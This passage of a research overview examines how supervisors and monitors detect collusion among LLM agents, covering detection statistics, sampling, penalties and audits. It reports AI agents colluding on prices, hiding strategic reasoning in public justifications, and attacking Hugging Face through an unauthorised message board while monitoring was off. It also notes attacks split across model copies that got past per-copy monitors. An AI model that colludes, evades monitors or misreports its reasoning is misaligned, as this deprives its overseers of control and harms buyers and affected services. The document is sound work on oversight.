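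The saving also depends on what SupervisorAgent is compared with. The researchers tested it with AWorld, a framework that has its own checking agent, called Guard, on 30 of the GAIA questions that used the most tokens.

| AWorld version | Correct of 30 | Tokens per question |
|---|---:|---:|
| No supervisor | 7 | 155,000 |
| Guard | 9 | 354,000 |
| SupervisorAgent | 11 | 224,000 |

The paper reports a 37% saving relative to Guard. Compared with no supervisor, SupervisorAgent increased token use by 45%. But it used fewer tokens per correct answer, about 612,000 instead of 665,000, so the increase may have been worthwhile.

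### Restarting a confused conversation

Correction can also aim to make more tasks succeed, even if the agents do more work. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) presents a monitor that predicts when a group is about to fail and restarts its conversation. In the paper, a "rogue" agent is one whose confusion could make the group fail, even if it has no bad intentions.

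The main test is a detective game. In one version, an agent has a description of the culprit and questions a second agent, which has descriptions of all ten suspects. In another, every agent has descriptions of the suspects but different clues about the culprit. Any agent that can accuse a suspect can end the game, so one confused agent can make the whole group lose.

The monitor works in four steps:

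1. Whenever an agent writes a suspect's number, the monitor records the probabilities that the model gave to the possible next tokens.
2. It calculates how uncertain the model was. One measure, entropy, is 1 bit when two suspects are equally likely and about 0.2 bits when the model favours one by 97% to 3%. Two other measures describe the shape of the probabilities.
3. A small classifier, trained on games with known results, uses some or all of these measures and the turn number to estimate the chance of success.
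4. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the monitor restarts the game, at most once or twice.

With one restart, the success rate rose by 6 to 11 percentage points in the two-agent version, depending on the model, and by 4 to 7 in the other version. In a harder game with 14 suspects, Llama-3.1-70B's success rate rose by 17.4 points with two restarts.

The largest reported gain, 20 percentage points, comes from the GovSim fishery. Agents can't undo a catch, so the monitor restarted only their latest discussion. With one model, the fish stock survived in 11 of 20 games instead of 7. The 95% intervals for the two rates overlap widely, so this gain is less certain than the smaller ones in the detective game.

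Restarts also take extra turns. Barbi and colleagues compared several monitors and interventions with Qwen-2.5-72B in the two-agent version. The last column shows the average number of turns divided by the success rate.

| Version | Success rate | Turns per game | Turns per solved game |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No intervention | 59.8% | 23.9 | 40 |
| Best monitor, one restart | 70.1% | 31.7 | 45 |
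| Best monitor, two restarts | 72.2% | 42.5 | 59 |
| Worst monitor | 62.0% | 30.6 | 49 |
| Restarting only the confused agent's step | 56.6% | 20.1 | 36 |

With the best monitor, the group solved more games but took more turns per solved game. The extra turns are worthwhile when failure has serious consequences, but not when the group could try another task instead. The second restart was especially inefficient, adding about 11 turns per game for a gain of 2 points.

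The worst monitor made games 28% longer, and its gain was small enough to be due to chance. At 62.5%, it did no better than the paper's best baseline. A weak monitor can restart conversations that were going well and leave failing ones alone. Restarting only the confused agent's step didn't help either, probably because the false information remained in the shared conversation.

Even a useful monitor raises false alarms. The researchers examined 50 restarts in games played by Llama-3.1-70B. In 24 cases an agent had shared false information, and in another 14 it had repeated questions, lost track of its role or forgotten what it had learned. They found no clear fault in the remaining 12. The monitor also requires the models' token probabilities, which some online services don't provide. It must be trained on examples of both success and failure, so a marketplace without a record of successful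 jobs couldn't train one.

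## How detection changes as the number of agents grows

Most tests for collusion compare agents with one another, and the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of agents. The 20 agents in the invented marketplace form 190 pairs. If the marketplace grew to 200 agents, it would have 19,900 pairs:

pairs = agents × (agents − 1) ÷ 2

The number of possible coalitions grows even faster. Each agent is either in a coalition or outside it, so 20 agents allow 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. Excluding the empty combination and the 20 single agents leaves 1,048,555 coalitions of two or more. With 200 agents, there are 2,535,650,040 groups of exactly five. A program that tested a million groups a second would take 42 minutes to test them all, but about 700 years to test every group of ten.

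As the number of agents grows, false alarms become a problem long before computing time does. Suppose a supervisor tests every pair of agents for matching bids, and the test flags 1% of innocent pairs. If no agents are colluding, the supervisor will raise about 2 false alarms with 20 agents and 199 with 200. It will raise roughly as many again each time it repeats the test on new data.

### What it costs to correct for many tests

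The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of any false alarm by the number of tests. With 190 pairs and a 5% limit on that risk, a supervisor can allow each pair a false-alarm rate of only 5% ÷ 190, or about 0.026%. Meeting that rate requires a higher threshold, so the supervisor misses more real cases.

The size of that loss depends on how far apart the scores of colluding and innocent pairs are. Suppose innocent pairs score 0 on average, colluding pairs score 4 on average, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At a 1% false-alarm rate per pair, the supervisor would catch 95% of colluding pairs. The table shows what happens after the correction.

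| | 20 agents | 200 agents | 1,200 agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pairs | 190 | 19,900 | 719,400 |
| False alarms at 1% per pair | 2 | 199 | 7,194 |
| Corrected rate per pair | 0.026% | 0.00025% | 0.000007% |
| Recall after correction | 70% | 29% | 10% |

A less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of flags that are wrong. Suppose ten of the 200 agents collude, which makes 45 guilty pairs. If the supervisor accepts that about 10% of its flags will be wrong, this method would flag about 30 of the guilty pairs and 3 innocent ones. The Bonferroni correction would flag about 13.

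The supervisor can also check whether the flagged pairs cluster within a small group of agents. At the uncorrected 1% rate, ten innocent agents would have an average of 0.45 flagged pairs among them, while the ten colluders would have about 43. That cluster would stand out among 199 scattered false alarms. But agents with the same owner or underlying model can also form clusters, so the supervisor would still need to rule out those explanations.

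More data would restore some of the lost recall. With 200 agents, about 2.4 times as many days of bids would bring recall back to 95% after the Bonferroni correction, if each day added independent evidence. But in the blockchain auctions that Xu and colleagues studied, longer records barely reduced the correlations of the most similar honest pairs. Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. At the corrected rate for 200 agents, a supervisor would need about 400,000 honest pairs to expect even one false alarm, so it would have to rely on an assumption about how the scores are distributed.

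### Searching for the most suspicious group

Scan statistics find the most unusual group without testing every possible one. Statisticians first developed them for regions on a map, and *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* adapts two of them to groups of agents. Each agent first receives a suspicion score, in this case from an activation probe. One of the scans then rates a group by this formula:

group score = (average of the group − average of everyone else) ÷ √(1 ÷ group size + 1 ÷ number of others)

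Dividing by the square root adjusts for group size, because the average score of one or two agents varies more by chance than the average of many. For any given size, the highest-rated group is the one made up of the highest-scoring agents. The supervisor can therefore sort the agents by score and test only the top one, the top two, and so on.

Suppose the five sellers in the invented marketplace score 2.9, 2.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.3.

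| Suspected group | Group average | Average of the others | Group score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top seller | 2.90 | 0.65 | 2.01 |
| Top two | 2.70 | 0.03 | 2.92 |
| Top three | 1.90 | −0.10 | 2.19 |
| Top four | 1.45 | −0.30 | 1.57 |

The scan identifies the top two sellers after four calculations and does not require the number of colluding sellers in advance. With 200 agents, it would need 199 calculations.

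This shortcut works only when each colluder looks suspicious on its own. It would miss buyers 3 and 8 in the earlier auction example, so a supervisor that looks for matching bids still has to compare pairs.

The formula may also work poorly in much larger groups than the paper tested. Suppose two colluders each score 4, while honest agents' scores follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Among eight agents, the two colluders would have a group score of about 4.9, usually the highest of any group. Among 200, their group score would be about 5.6, but the higher-scoring half of the market would score about 11 by chance, so the scan would flag roughly half the market.

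The paper's other scan checks whether each agent's score looks more like a colluder's or an honest agent's. In the same example, it would flag every agent that scored above 2, which would include the two colluders and about four or five of the 198 honest agents.

### The live alarm for groups of three to eight

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* also tested an alarm that runs while agents are talking, on groups of three to eight. It caught 93% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. For this result, the alarm used a simpler rule than the scans, firing if any agent's latest score was high enough. It usually fired in the same round that the colluders received their instruction, because the probe mostly detects the instruction.

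The alarm could raise more false alarms than intended when the instructions used new wording. Setting the threshold on a separate wording brought the false-alarm rate back to 1%, with a recall of 86%.

The scans were useful for naming the colluders. Before the vote, the scan that uses the formula above identified the coalition exactly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a text classifier's suspects had an overlap of 0.56 with the real coalition, and the best LLM judge's had 0.29. But as an alarm, the scan did worse than the highest single score, catching 76% of attempts before the vote at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 86%. The scan's success at naming the coalition also depended partly on detecting the instruction.

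An alarm based on the highest score of any agent in a group needs a higher threshold as the group grows, because each additional agent is another chance of a high score. If the agents' scores are independent, a threshold that gives false alarms in 1% of groups of eight would give them in about 22% of groups of 200.

### How much a large group can write

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a test of hacking skill attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

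Within hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the group and sent over a thousand messages. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so a supervisor wouldn't have known which 1,200 to read. Even 20,000 agents would form about 200 million pairs.

The incident shows how much a supervisor might have to read, but it didn't test a supervisor. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company's monitors, which read models' reasoning, did not run on these tests. Anderson writes that OpenAI had intentionally disabled monitoring. Some other security tools were working, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one alerted the company on June 27 and that another alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover what the agents were doing.

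OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect a new incident, because OpenAI had used what it learned from this one to make the monitor better at catching such behaviour. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate.

The investigation shows how hard such records are to read. METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits. They could not read everything themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often passed work to sub-agents.

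The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One, for example, failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model as the analysis agents, so the investigators could not rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately misled them.

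METR believes a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Its experience is a reason for caution about very long records, but it did not measure how accuracy changed with transcript length, and the complexity of the incident or the choice of model may also have contributed to the errors.

A supervisor that misses only a small share of relevant passages can still miss a group pattern. Suppose it notices 90% of them and must find one passage from each of five sellers to recognize a price agreement. If its misses are independent, it will find all five only 59% of the time.

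### Reading only some of the agents

When a supervisor can't read everything, reading a random sample of agents works badly for finding evidence that involves two agents. If it reads 20 of 200 agents, each agent has a 10% chance of being read, but the chance that it reads both members of a particular pair is only (20 ÷ 200) × (19 ÷ 199), or 0.95%. Even if it recognises 80% of the colluding pairs it reads, it finds less than 1% of all colluding pairs on average.

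The marketplace could instead assign 20 of the 200 agents to each of ten supervisors. Every agent would then have a supervisor reading it, but two randomly chosen agents would have only a 9.5% chance (19 ÷ 199) of sharing one. Changing the groups every day would make it more likely that the two share a supervisor at some point, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Agents read per day | Pair read together on a given day | Pair read together at least once in 30 days |
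|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One supervisor, random 20 agents | 20 | 0.95% | 25% |
| Ten supervisors, random 20 agents each | 200 | 9.5% | 95% |

Watching a pair of agents together for one day may not be enough to detect collusion. A test that needs 14 consecutive days of prices would fail if the supervisor were assigned different agents every morning. The marketplace should therefore keep all agents' prices and bids in one place and rotate only which agents' messages each supervisor reads.

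Larger coalitions are easier to notice, but a single supervisor is less likely to oversee all the members. If five agents collude, there is a 68% chance that at least two of them share one of the ten supervisors, but only about a 1 in 16,000 chance that all five do.

Random sampling works better when a single record reveals the misconduct. If 700 of 20,000 agents took part in an attack, a random sample of 100 would include at least one participant 97% of the time. Many agents in the Hugging Face incident discussed the group openly in their reasoning, so one transcript could have exposed the message board, though not how many other agents were involved.

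The supervisor can also choose its sample by risk. In the Hugging Face tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI found that these tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to join. A supervisor could have used both facts to choose what to read first, although OpenAI recognised the pattern only afterwards.

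In the larger invented marketplace, suppose both colluders are among 40 agents that the supervisor considers risky. If it reads 20 of those 40, its chance of reading both colluders rises from 0.95% to 24%. If either colluder is outside the 40, it has no chance of reading both, so the supervisor should choose part of its sample at random.

### Keeping the evidence together

Supervisors that divide up the agents need a way to combine their findings. OpenAI's staff had this problem. According to OpenAI, one internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 didn't know about the board, and their repairs happened to erase it, but agents had built another by July 8.

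**Shared summaries** use the fewest resources of the options. Each of the ten supervisors could send the others a short report, but the report may leave out a detail that matters only alongside another supervisor's evidence. METR's analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Summaries should therefore include fixed facts as well as opinions, such as whom each agent contacted, which shared notes it read and when it changed its price. In the earlier example, those facts could let a supervisor that reads only sellers 2 and 4 connect their price rise with seller 1's shared note.

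**Layered supervisors** pass reports upwards. One top supervisor could read the ten reports and ask for the original records when two reports seem connected. With 1,200 agents and 20 agents per supervisor, there would be 60 reports, which might require another layer. Every layer adds a chance to lose evidence, and supervisors built on similar models can make the same mistake at each level. The top supervisor should also read some original records at random to find what the lower ones miss.

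**Grouping by interaction graph** puts agents that deal with one another under the same supervisor. If each of the 200 agents exchanges messages with six others, the graph has 600 links. At a 1% false-alarm rate, testing only those links would produce 6 false alarms, compared with 199 from testing every pair. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* describes supporting evidence from Makins and colleagues (2026), who split an attack among several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

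A graph of the Hugging Face message board would also have revealed an organiser. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which METR estimates was about 10% of all assignments sent while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work from this agent, directly or through others.

But a supervisor can group agents only by the links it knows about. OpenAI had intended these agents to be isolated, so a graph of permitted contacts would have had no links between them. A supervisor should also link agents that read or change the same shared storage. It would still need the price tests to detect tacit collusion.

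**Screening with a program before a language model reads the evidence** works best for numerical data. A program can calculate all 19,900 correlations between 200 agents' bids without a language model, so the supervisor needs to read only the flagged pairs. If the screen works as in the earlier example, it catches 95% of colluding pairs and flags 1% of innocent ones. A language model might then read each flagged pair's evidence, recognising 80% of the colluding pairs and wrongly confirming 5% of the innocent ones. If the two stages make independent errors, together they catch 76% of colluding pairs and leave about 10 false alarms.

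The language model would still have to open most agents' records, because the 199 innocent pairs that pass the screen would involve about 173 of the 200 agents. To reduce the reading, the model should read only the days and messages related to each match, or the marketplace should use a stricter screen. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the screen would pass about 20 innocent pairs involving about 36 agents, but it would catch 82% of colluding pairs, and the combined recall would fall to about 65%.

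Evidence that a screen misses also goes unread. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of intrusion. A later search for any contact with the main message board returned 1,196. To check whether the final collection was complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this it estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A marketplace could use the same method to estimate how much its own records leave out.

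### Do larger groups find it harder to collude?

Detection becomes harder as groups grow, but tacit collusion may too. Economists have long argued that a seller gains more by undercutting a large cartel, which also has more members to keep in line. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* with two to five sellers, all using the same open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The sellers were prompted to value future profits and could see up to 100 rounds of past prices, but they could not send messages.

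The researchers ran each market ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. They counted collusion as sustained when all the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds in a row. The last two columns below were recalculated from the paper's demand formula.

| Sellers | Rounds until sustained | Average price | Published rise over competitive price | Recalculated competitive price | Recalculated rise |
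|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 195.1 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 208.3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 542.1 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | Not within 1,000 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

The published price rises understate how far prices exceeded competitive levels in larger markets, because Keppo and colleagues compare every market with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as more sellers join, so the $1.51 that five sellers charged was about 15% above the competitive price for five, even though their prices never settled. That $1.51 is the average of the lowest price in each market's final round, so the typical price may have been higher.

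Three sellers charged more than two did, averaging $2.00, the price that would maximise their joint profit under the formula. The results support the idea that tacit collusion weakens with four or five sellers, but not that every additional seller makes a market more competitive.

The number of rounds alone is a poor measure of collusion. Two sellers prompted to care only about immediate profit also met the 5% test, after 159 rounds on average, but at the competitive price. The test also becomes harder to meet as sellers join, because one seller with an unusual price can interrupt the 100 rounds.

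Large markets are also likely to include more varied agents. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient seller with one that cared only about immediate profit, the price rise above the competitive level fell from 22% to 10%. When one of two patient sellers couldn't see its rival's past prices, the rise was 7%. But a pair made up of a larger and a smaller model still charged 21% above the competitive level, although its prices took 458 rounds on average to settle.

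These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's pricing game of three to eight agents, in which those with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. The main difference is that Anthropic's agents could talk. Eight sellers with a private channel can propose a price and agree to it, so they don't have to guess what each rival will do next, as five sellers that only watch prices must. Anthropic's agents could also match prices through a public board without a direct channel, but Anthropic doesn't report whether this became harder as the group grew.

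The two experiments also used different models and measured different things. An agreement in the third round shows that agents have made a plan, while Keppo and colleagues required 100 rounds of similar prices. They repeated some two-seller tests with the newer GPT-5-mini and found a 57% price rise, but did not test it with more sellers, so it's unclear whether a more capable model could keep prices high in a larger group without messages.

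The agents that attacked Hugging Face had even less reason to break away from their group. They weren't competing for the same buyers, and many shared the goal of finding a way to cheat on the test. One agent's discovery could help hundreds of others, so the group became more capable as it grew. A supervisor should not assume that large coalitions are unlikely just because large cartels are hard to maintain.

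The results for whole markets don't rule out small coalitions within them. Five sellers out of 200 would struggle to raise the general price, because buyers could go elsewhere, but they could still rig an auction for a particular block of hours if few other agents wanted it. The supervisor would then have to find five agents among 200, which is harder than in a smaller market because there are more possible groups.

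None of these studies measures how one supervisor's accuracy changes between tens and thousands of agents. The live alarm covers groups of three to eight, and the Hugging Face reports describe a single incident without a working supervisor. A useful test would give the same supervisor the same reading budget with 20, 200 and 2,000 agents and report recall and false alarms at each size. It would need some trials with the coalition fixed at five members and others with it fixed at a quarter of the group. The first would show whether the supervisor can still find a small coalition as the group grows, and the second would show whether having more colluders makes detection easier.

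## Deciding when to act on an alarm and what to do

A supervisor that acts on every alarm can punish more innocent agents than guilty ones. Suppose a marketplace runs 10,000 episodes, of which 100 involve collusion. The best decision probe in the earlier section on activations had a recall of 0.45 and a 1% false-alarm rate. A monitor with the same rates would flag 45 of the collusive episodes and 99 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so only 31% of its 144 alarms would be correct.

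### How likely guilt must be

Let p be the probability that a flagged agent is guilty, C the cost of intervening against an innocent agent, and L the loss from leaving a real case alone. Acting on the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and ignoring it has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is therefore better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

At a precision of 31%, acting is worthwhile only if L is more than 2.2 times C. If blocking an order in the invented marketplace costs an innocent buyer $100, the supervisor should block an order on this alarm alone only if a collusive order would cause more than $220 of harm.

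The answer changes a great deal with how common collusion is, even if the monitor stays the same.

| Collusive episodes in 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | L must exceed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 4% | 22 × C |
| 100 | 45 | 99 | 31% | 2.2 × C |
| 1,000 | 450 | 90 | 83% | 0.2 × C |

The operator of a new marketplace won't know which row applies. The most direct way to find out is to have people investigate a random sample of alarms and count how many are right. Precision is an average across alarms, so an alarm far above the threshold deserves more weight than one that barely crosses it.

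L should include only the harm that the response would prevent. If a warning stops one case of collusion in ten, only a tenth of the harm counts, and the warning is worth sending only if its downsides are very small. The supervisor's operator therefore needs to know how well each response works.

### From closer reading to suspension

Idowu and colleagues propose matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak alarm would lead to more scrutiny, a moderately confident audit to restricted communication, and strong evidence to sanctions.

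**Closer reading** comes first because it doesn't restrict the agent. Suppose a second monitor rereads the 144 flagged episodes and confirms 80% of the real cases and 5% of the innocent ones. That leaves 36 real cases and about 5 innocent ones, a precision of 88%. But if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first monitor and confirms half the innocent cases, precision rises only to 42%.

**Asking the agent** is useful when the supervisor can check the answer. If a buyer says it is holding 120 hours for a Friday job, the supervisor can ask it to name the job and then check whether that job runs. A plausible explanation alone proves little. In the study by Lee and Park, GPT-5 sellers' stated reasoning closely matched what drove their prices, yet they charged more than the competitive price.

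The remaining automatic responses restrict the agent, so they need stronger evidence as the cost of a mistake rises. The costs below are invented.

| Response | Evidence it needs | C | L | Probability of guilt needed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Delay an order for an hour | An alarm that cites particular records | $10 | $90 | 10% |
| Set a quota for a day, or charge a fee for idle hours | Measured idle hours while other buyers go without | $60 | $240 | 20% |
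| Block an order | A clear breach of a published rule, or a message with an action that matches it | $100 | $150 | 40% |
| Suspend a seller for five days | Repeated breaches after a warning, shown by more than one kind of evidence | $3,000 | $1,000 | 75% |

With these costs, a 31% chance of guilt could justify a delay or a quota, but not a blocked order or a suspension. Idowu and colleagues also suggest narrower restrictions, such as closing a communication channel, removing access to shared memory, or letting an agent deal with only a few partners. They warn that harsh sanctions on all coordination could discourage useful cooperation. Wasted work usually calls for an even milder response, such as the hints SupervisorAgent gives.

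**Human review** should come before any response that is hard to reverse, but reviewers have limited time. At half an hour per alarm, reviewing all 144 alarms would take 72 hours, while reviewing the 41 that remain after the second monitor's check would take about 20. Reviewers should see possible innocent explanations for the agent's behavior alongside the evidence against it, because a summary written only to support the alarm could lead them to repeat the monitor's mistake.

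### Keeping evidence that an owner can contest

Suppose the supervisor fines buyer 1 in the invented marketplace for leaving 300 hours idle, and the buyer's owner replies that the hours were a reserve for a busy day. To settle the dispute, a reviewer needs the evidence as it stood when the supervisor acted. The supervisor should save:

- the exact version of the rule in force;
- the original records, including any that favour the buyer, such as its past busy days;
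- the calculation, the threshold and the monitor's measured false-alarm rate;
- the penalty, when it starts and ends, and who approved it.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market with much of this record-keeping. Each run starts with a published file that sets out the rules, the penalties and how a firm can regain good standing. A separate log records every case, its evidence and any penalty the system imposed or considered and refused. The system can add entries to this log but can't change old ones. Each entry carries a cryptographic hash of the rules, a short code that would change if anyone altered them.

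The detector in that market is an ordinary program with fixed thresholds, so a reviewer could rerun it on the same data and get the same result. A language model may give a different answer the second time, so a marketplace that uses an LLM judge should also save the judge's prompt, model version and original response.

A hash can show that the rules haven't changed, but not that they were fair or that the records were accurate, so someone other than the supervisor should decide the appeal. Successful appeals also reveal false alarms, although counting only those would miss false alarms against owners who never appealed.

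Penalties need to apply to an agent's owner as well as the agent. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost, so a penalty on one copy may not affect its replacement. They also note that investigators may be unable to trace collusion to any particular agent. In that case, changing the market's rules would be fairer than picking an agent to punish. A later section discusses who may impose these measures on agents from different companies.

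### The best intervention depends on the model

*Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez, ICML workshop, 2026) tested three ways of intervening in a repeated market with two sellers. Under passive logging, the overseer only recorded what the sellers did; under one-shot revision, a seller could reconsider its price once; and under a hard veto, the overseer could refuse the price. The sellers ran on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Chat V3 or GPT-5.4 mini.

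The ranking of the interventions from best to worst reversed between models. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, and revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above it under all three interventions. On an index of how far prices exceeded the competitive level, the estimated effect was −0.89 for the veto and −0.46 for revision. An operator who looked only at those estimates would choose the veto for every seller, though it was not the best for every model.

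The sellers' notes suggest why they responded differently. Anto and Vazquez describe each model as forming a "theory of the rule". DeepSeek treated the overseer's price cap as a target to exceed, GPT-5.4 mini treated it as a limit to stay just under, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about it as something it had discovered about the market. If the invented marketplace capped fast hours at $15 when the competitive price was $12, sellers that behaved like GPT-5.4 mini might charge $14.95, obeying the rule but still overcharging buyers by almost $3. How well a cap works therefore depends on how accurate the estimate of the competitive price is.

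The experiment also compared three sources of information about each seller's strategy: its private notes, its public justification, and a structured field for disclosing the strategy. Some public justifications left out strategic reasoning that appeared in the private notes. The paper calls this cosmetic compliance. In other cases, even the notes did not make the strategy clear. The disclosure field was the cleanest source, but none of the three reliably showed how the seller understood the rule. After intervening, a supervisor should check what happens to prices before it accepts a seller's claim that it complied.

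### Warnings, penalties and new competitors

Warnings are easy to issue, but agents often have no reason to obey them. Huang and colleagues found that agents could continue with harmful strategies after a warning or an instruction to behave fairly, as long as those strategies were advantageous and nothing in the environment enforced the rule.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a warning with two stronger measures. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers set prices for 300 rounds. They could see each other's past prices but could not send messages. One version of their prompt included an instruction not to undermine profitability, and another included a reminder that lower prices usually sell more. Garra ran each combination of prompt and intervention seven times and averaged the last 50 rounds. On the price index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price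 that maximizes the sellers' joint profit.

| Intervention | Index, prompt about profitability | Runs above the competitive price | Index, prompt about lower prices |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | −0.17 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | −0.04 |
| Hidden penalty for overcharging | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | −0.09 |
| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | −0.57 |

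The hidden penalty reduced the profit that each seller saw after a round:

profit shown = actual profit − chance of detection × accumulated overcharge

The chance of detection rose with the average price. A seller with an actual profit of $600, a 20% chance of detection and an accumulated overcharge of $500 would see a profit of $500. The sellers didn't know the formula, and a search of their plans found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. Under the prompt about profitability, the penalty took less than 5% of profits on average in the last 50 rounds.

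Garra based this penalty on a 2005 economic model of cartels by Joseph Harrington. In that model, penalties that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on because they give it a reason to charge less, while a fixed fine alone doesn't lower that price.

The results favour the penalty over the warning, but seven runs per condition are too few to measure the difference precisely. Garra also reports that the gap between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant under either measure, but the gap may remain, since small samples often fail to detect a real difference. The gap narrowed partly because sellers with the second prompt raised their prices when warned. Hidden penalties are hard to reconcile with a right of appeal, because owners can't contest a rule they don't know about.

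Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but a marketplace can't do that as easily as it can send a warning. It also lowered the competitive benchmark from about $1.47 to $1.38, so its index in the table is relative to a lower price. Prices below the benchmark may be good for buyers in the short run, but they aren't a return to normal competition.

Penalties had already worked on simpler pricing programs. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chica and colleagues of Q-learning agents that set prices for competing platforms. The researchers changed the learning rule to penalize an agent whenever its price exceeded the market average. As they raised the penalty, collusion fell sharply toward zero. A marketplace could use this method only on agents whose learning it controls. The rule could also miss collusion in a market where every seller charges the same high price.

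### Published rules with rising fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether published penalties work better than a written ban. Their experiment used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Two firms made the same two products and could collude without exchanging messages if each concentrated on one product and left the other to its rival.

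The researchers scored this division of the market from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). Some specialisation is normal when firms have different costs, so the researchers compared the firms' output with what independent, profit-maximising firms would produce. They ran each of three regimes 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and pairs of these models.

| | No rules | Written ban in the prompt | Published rules with penalties |
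|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban made little difference on average. With the ban, GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 2.93 to 3.60, while Grok-4 Fast's fell from 3.20 to 2.40. The enforced rules lowered the score for all three models and all three pairs.

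Enforcement began with a warning. If the pattern continued, the firm was fined. Fines started at 35% of the firm's profit for the round and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. The last step was suspension for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Firms could earn credits towards a lower fine by behaving competitively for two rounds. Across the 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It refused 244 other requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern hadn't lasted long enough.

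These results are strong evidence that the firms responded to the rules, but weaker evidence that buyers benefited. The detector and the final score both used specialisation and concentration, and firms received notices to diversify, so they could improve their score by satisfying the detector. The 16% fall in profits may also include the fines, so it doesn't show how much prices fell. Since 81 of the 90 runs involved a warning or penalty, measuring how often the system punishes innocent firms would require a separate test on firms known to be competing.

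The theory behind the penalties is that collusion stops paying when

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from colluding

Suppose collusion earns a hypothetical seller $600 in the period that one check covers. If the supervisor catches 45% of colluding sellers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, the fine must be at least $1,364 to remove the advantage of colluding. It would be $1,333 if honest sellers were never fined. If the supervisor fined every agent flagged in the opening example, 99 of the 144 fines would fall on innocent agents.

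A less sensitive monitor requires larger fines, and larger fines do more damage when the monitor is wrong. Adding the second monitor described earlier would lower recall to 36% and raise the necessary fine to about $1,670. But it would reduce the number of innocent agents fined from 99 to about 5, which seems well worth the higher fine.

### When collusion continues after the response

A penalty designed to prevent collusion may not stop agents that already have a habit of it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents that reviewed code. In each episode, each agent checked a different function for bugs, then accepted or rejected its partner's check. A rule allowed an agent to accept the check only after receiving the complete log of how its partner had done it. The logs were too long for the 200-character messages the agents could send, so they could obey the rule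 only by rejecting the check, but they usually earned more by accepting it.

Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted. After a pair had colluded twice, he saved its history and resumed it under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted, based on 15 saved histories per model.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
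|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
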